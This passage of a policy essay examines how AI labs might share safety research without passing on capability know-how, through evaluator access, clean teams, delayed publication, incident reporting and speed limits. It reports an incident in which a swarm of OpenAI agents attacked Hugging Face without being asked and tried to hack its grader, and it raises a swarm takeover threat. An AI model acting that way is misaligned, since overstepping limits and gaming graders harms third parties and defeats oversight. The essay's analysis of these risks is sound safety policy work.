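Other opponents think large labs want an exemption to protect themselves from competition. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports Ferguson's personal view that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulation and an exemption. He argued that regulation would keep out challengers while the exemption let the established companies work together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that in October the administration called the companies' request "moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse".

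The car cases give these critics some support, since companies in both cases described their meetings as technical cooperation. One of the Chamber's experts also mentioned a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Senate bill, however, would make companies prove their purpose and would protect small developers as well as large ones. But a small developer left out of the talks would learn little about a joint delay from a confidential notice, and the Justice Department might struggle to judge whether a stated danger was real.

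Protecting the established labs would probably slow capability progress if it reduced the number of serious competitors. In Gan's model, three racing labs get through the takeoff period almost ten months sooner than two. So the outcome Ferguson fears could also produce the slower pace Amodei wants, while leaving customers with fewer choices and perhaps higher prices. The effect on safety is less certain. AI might become safer if the remaining labs used the extra time for safety work. But if they settled on a common minimum, as the German carmakers did, they would have less reason to improve on it, and there might be no outsider left to show that better safeguards were possible.

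## Can labs share safety work without sharing capability know-how?

US law lets labs share most safety research, provided they don't also agree to hold back their products. The labs decide how much capability know-how goes along with it. They can choose which subjects to share, who handles the information and when it comes out, and they can accept a limit on their speed in return.

### Choosing the subject

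In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. They look for parts of AI safety that rivals could share as easily. Their study focuses on countries, mainly the United States and China, but most of the reasoning also applies to companies.

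The study considers four risks. Cooperation could advance the frontier for everyone, help one rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The first two matter most for how fast capabilities advance.

| Area of work | Could it advance the frontier? | Could it help a rival catch up? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification, such as confirming how much computing power a training run used | Unlikely, since it mostly confirms what the developer already knows | Usually avoidable, though some methods could reveal unknown properties of a model |
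| Protocols, meaning written procedures and best practices | No, if they only set down existing knowledge | Hardly, if everyone already has that knowledge |
| Infrastructure, such as shared software and computers | Possibly, but plenty of similar tools already exist | Possibly, though partners would probably notice |
| Evaluations | Not directly, but a hard test can become a target | Yes, if they include elicitation methods |

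Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be easier areas for rivals to cooperate in than infrastructure and evaluations, but their ranking accounts for all four risks. If the only worry is how fast the frontier advances, evaluations look better than infrastructure. Evaluations seem to rank low mainly because they can help a rival catch up and because some, such as tests of hacking skill, involve secrets. A lab that wants to protect its lead therefore has reason to share less than one that worries only about overall speed.

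Labs could also share evaluation software while keeping elicitation methods to themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes Inspect, a tool for running tests. Elicitation methods may be hard to screen out, though, because some are very short. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" once greatly improved its results on many tasks.

A draft report on collaboration between labs similarly classed risk assessments, red-teaming, outside audits, incident reports and background checks as safer areas for collaboration, and evaluations, alignment techniques and cybersecurity as riskier ones. Cybersecurity is presumably riskier because a detailed description of a lab's defences would help thieves.

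Both rankings rest on expert judgement. Neither group measured how capabilities changed after labs shared work, and Bucknall and colleagues left the benefits of sharing each subject for later work to assess. Those benefits matter because the subjects that reveal the least know-how are often the least useful for fixing a model. For example, an audit can show that a model deceives its users, but a lab needs alignment techniques to train one that doesn't.

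### Sending in testers instead of rivals

A lab can let an independent tester study its model and publish the results without revealing the lab's methods, so rivals can't learn those methods directly. In 2024 the American and British government testing institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. Other labs could read how o1 did on hacking, biology and software tasks, but not how OpenAI had trained it.

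Anthropic has since given testers much more access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Six METR staff work in its offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can remove non-public information. METR may then disclose the removal and whether any findings depended on the removed material. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) notes that under earlier, weaker terms, Anthropic could have blocked the review altogether, although it made no redactions.

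METR used its access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the study, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data. METR concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

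METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so the public got their conclusion without it. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

So at least one frontier lab believes, or says it believes, that its rivals would speed up if they could read such a file. The information is also commercially valuable, so a company would want to withhold it anyway. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, gave both reasons in a letter to a House of Commons committee on 4 December. White declined to give the committee the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

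A tester can correct a misleading impression without revealing the data behind it. Anthropic's public risk report in August described AI's boost to the company's research speed as large but less than twofold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes the private version as less certain, with a central estimate just below twofold and a higher figure considered plausible. METR, which reviewed the report, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

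This only works if people trust the tester. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) thinks people shouldn't trust METR, because it has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR also works in a research centre that hosts some AI lab staff. That could compromise secrecy as well as independence, since people who know one lab's secrets may share facilities with people from another.

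### Separated teams and delayed publication

Companies planning a merger need to compare costs and customers before the deal closes, but they will still be competitors if it falls through. They often set up a "clean team", a small group that sees both companies' secrets and passes on only summaries. Its members usually stay out of jobs such as pricing, sometimes for months after a failed deal.

Two labs could do the same with the practice tasks they use in reinforcement learning. The team would look for tasks that reward cheating and tell each lab which of its own to fix, without revealing how the other lab builds its tasks. This would prevent the labs from sharing much of the know-how that ordinary joint research passes on. But the labs would have to keep the team's members away from capability work until what they had seen was out of date, perhaps for a year. The people best qualified to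 find bad training tasks are often people who train models, and many of them would refuse to stop for that long.

A lab can instead publish its work late. Suppose a finding would leak to a rival at random after $m$ months on average, and the lab publishes it after $d$ months. Publication then saves the rival an average of

$$m\,e^{-d/m}$$

months. The table uses a leak time of six months.

| When the lab publishes | Time that publication saves the rival | Rival's average wait for the finding |
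| --- | --- | --- |
| At once | 6 months | None |
| After 3 months | 3.6 months | 2.4 months |
| After 6 months | 2.2 months | 3.8 months |
| After 12 months | 0.8 months | 5.2 months |

Each row adds up to six months. If a method makes models both safer and more capable, each month of delay denies the rival a month of both gains. Delay makes more sense when a lab can split the finding, publishing a warning now and the method later. Computer security has a similar custom. Google's Project Zero tells a software maker about a flaw immediately and normally waits 90 days before publishing the details.

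Labs can also limit who sees a finding. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Information about vulnerabilities and threats is mostly useful for defense, but a lab that learns a rival's model has a dangerous new ability also learns that the ability is achievable, and may conclude that it has fallen behind.

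Sharing a finding only among frontier labs does little to slow capabilities progress at the frontier, because those labs are the ones best able to use it. The restriction mainly stops other labs from catching up, and it also leaves them without the safety knowledge.

### Reporting accidents as airlines do

American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and near misses in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days.

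A standards body or government institute could play NASA's role for AI. Bucknall and colleagues point out that labs and governments would first need to agree on what counts as an incident and who should be told what about it. Existing public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that stay inside a company. For serious cases, the White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China.

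Incident reports describe failures, so they reveal little about how to build stronger models. Sharing them could still lead to risk compensation, where labs that avoid each other's accidents feel able to move faster. The practice does little harm to safety, though a lab might hide incidents if it expects lawsuits or bad publicity.

But AI labs may learn less from each other's reports than airlines do. Many airlines fly the same few types of aircraft, so a fault that one airline finds often exists in its rivals' fleets. Each lab trains its own models, so a report has to contain enough detail for another lab to check whether its own models behave the same way.

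### What a report can leave out

The incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face is a useful test case. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the grader scoring them.

Suppose, with invented details, that this happened in one of every 200 runs because the reward was based on the group's total score, with no penalty for breaking into other computers.

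| Information | What another lab could do with it | What the report should contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agents did, step by step | Search its own records for the same pattern | All of it, apart from working attack code |
| The agents' tools, network access and ways of sending messages | Set up a similar test | A general description |
| How often it happened | Decide how many tests to run | The number of bad runs and the total |
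| How staff noticed, and how long it took | Find gaps in its own monitoring | All of it |
| The flaw in the reward | Check its own rewards | The flaw, but not the practice tasks |
| The fix | Avoid fixes that don't work | Whether it worked, with details only for labs that have the same flaw |
| Training data, computing power and the software that coordinates the agents | Copy the training setup | Nothing |

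The frequency is easy to overlook, but sharing it is useful and reveals almost nothing about how to build a model. A lab whose own models go wrong just as often would have a 78 percent chance of missing the behaviour in 50 test runs, and might conclude that its models were safe. It would need about 600 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

The flaw in the reward is harder to describe without sharing capability know-how. A rival would learn from even one sentence about it that OpenAI trains agents in groups and scores them together, which the rival may not have tried. Removing that sentence would make the report much less useful, because other labs would know about the problem without knowing where to look for it.

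METR's report on the incident had a methods appendix but left out the evaluators' prompts and code. Cotra, who worked on the report, thinks a careful reader could interpret the incident about as well as the people who wrote the report (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). If so, leaving out the prompts and code did little to hinder readers' understanding of the incident.

### When filtering removes too much

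Cotra also makes what is probably the best argument against filtering, which is that labs developing common safety standards need to know what their competitors do in enough detail to reproduce it on their own systems and test it. Researchers at AI companies already read rivals' safety reports to learn how they handle practical problems such as monitoring, but the reports are often too general to help much. Private exchanges could in theory supply the detail, but Cotra says labs have tried this and found it very difficult.

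Labs can share warnings without sharing capability know-how much more easily than they can share methods. A lab can act on a warning without knowing how the other company trains its models. To copy a method of alignment training, it may need the data, the reward and a list of the settings that failed, all of which could also help it train more capable models. Some of the methods that would do most to make models safer are therefore the hardest to share without giving away capability know-how.

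Sharing safety work without capability know-how also works badly when the work is about how fast a lab is progressing. METR could explain the Hugging Face attack without OpenAI's training secrets, but much of the evidence that Anthropic is speeding up consists of facts about how it makes progress. Hiding those facts may slow its rivals a little, but it also keeps outside scientists from checking a finding that governments may want to act on.

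Cotra argues that these scientists bring fresh ideas and different incentives, since they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain far less than the companies from going faster. They also help people judge evaluators such as METR. If METR publishes only its verdicts, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is doing a good job.

One partial remedy is to publish a list of what was left out. METR's November report has a table showing which important evidence the evaluators could and couldn't discuss. Labs could also let an outside body decide what to redact, which would make it harder to pass off commercial secrecy as caution. Neither remedy would give another lab the details it needs to reproduce a method.

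### Sharing safety work and limiting speed

If labs can't filter out the know-how without losing too much, they could share more freely and limit how fast they use it. In his September essay, Amodei proposes such limits, although not as a condition for sharing research. He argues for slowing down because AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, as it increasingly helps to build its successors. He also warns that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

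Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

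Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for legislation, including a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely.

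Under a firm limit on capability, know-how that would otherwise have brought the next model forward by three months wouldn't change its date. If the limit rose as safety improved, better safety methods would bring later models forward, as they do for the pacing firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but no faster than the safeguards allowed.

Some of Amodei's critics accept his aim but object to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would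 give the decision to a citizens' assembly independent of labs and governments.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) questions Anthropic's wider strategy of leading the field and drawing other companies towards its safety practices. Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so on that view the safety gained isn't worth the extra speed.

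Pacing might not slow progress much in the long run. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". OpenAI's pauses in August show how an accident can hold up research, and by avoiding such accidents, labs might win back some of the time they lose by going slower. But those pauses were short, so the saving would have to come from preventing something worse.

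Labs also need a reason to keep to a limit. Askell and colleagues list five things that help rivals cooperate: trust, large shared gains, small losses for a company whose partner cheats, small gains from cheating, and large shared losses if everybody cheats. Shared safety work could be one of the shared gains, and labs could cut off a member that went too fast, but that would leave the fastest lab without the latest safety methods.

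### Measuring a lab's speed

A speed limit on AI progress requires a way to measure that progress. Suppose a law allowed labs to progress at up to 1.5 times their earlier rate. METR's main estimate for Anthropic, based on an index of benchmark scores, is 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Even eleven weeks of inside access would not have been enough to determine whether Anthropic was breaking the law.

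Computing power is easier to count, though methods for verifying its use are still at an early stage. These methods would have to withstand tampering, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest spot checks on chip shipments as a backup. Inspectors might also see more than they should, such as a data centre's security systems. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, dealt with a similar problem by allowing only certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An inspector's equipment could likewise report only the total computing power used in a training run, without revealing anything about the model.

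However, a limit on computing power makes shared know-how more important, because labs can still get more from the chips they are allowed to use. In the earlier example of two labs that swap training tricks, each lab gains four tricks that together cut the computing power it needs by 34 percent. Under a fixed limit, this would have the same effect as raising the limit by 52 percent. Labs that chose this kind of limit would therefore have to keep filtering what they share, or lower the limit as their methods improved.
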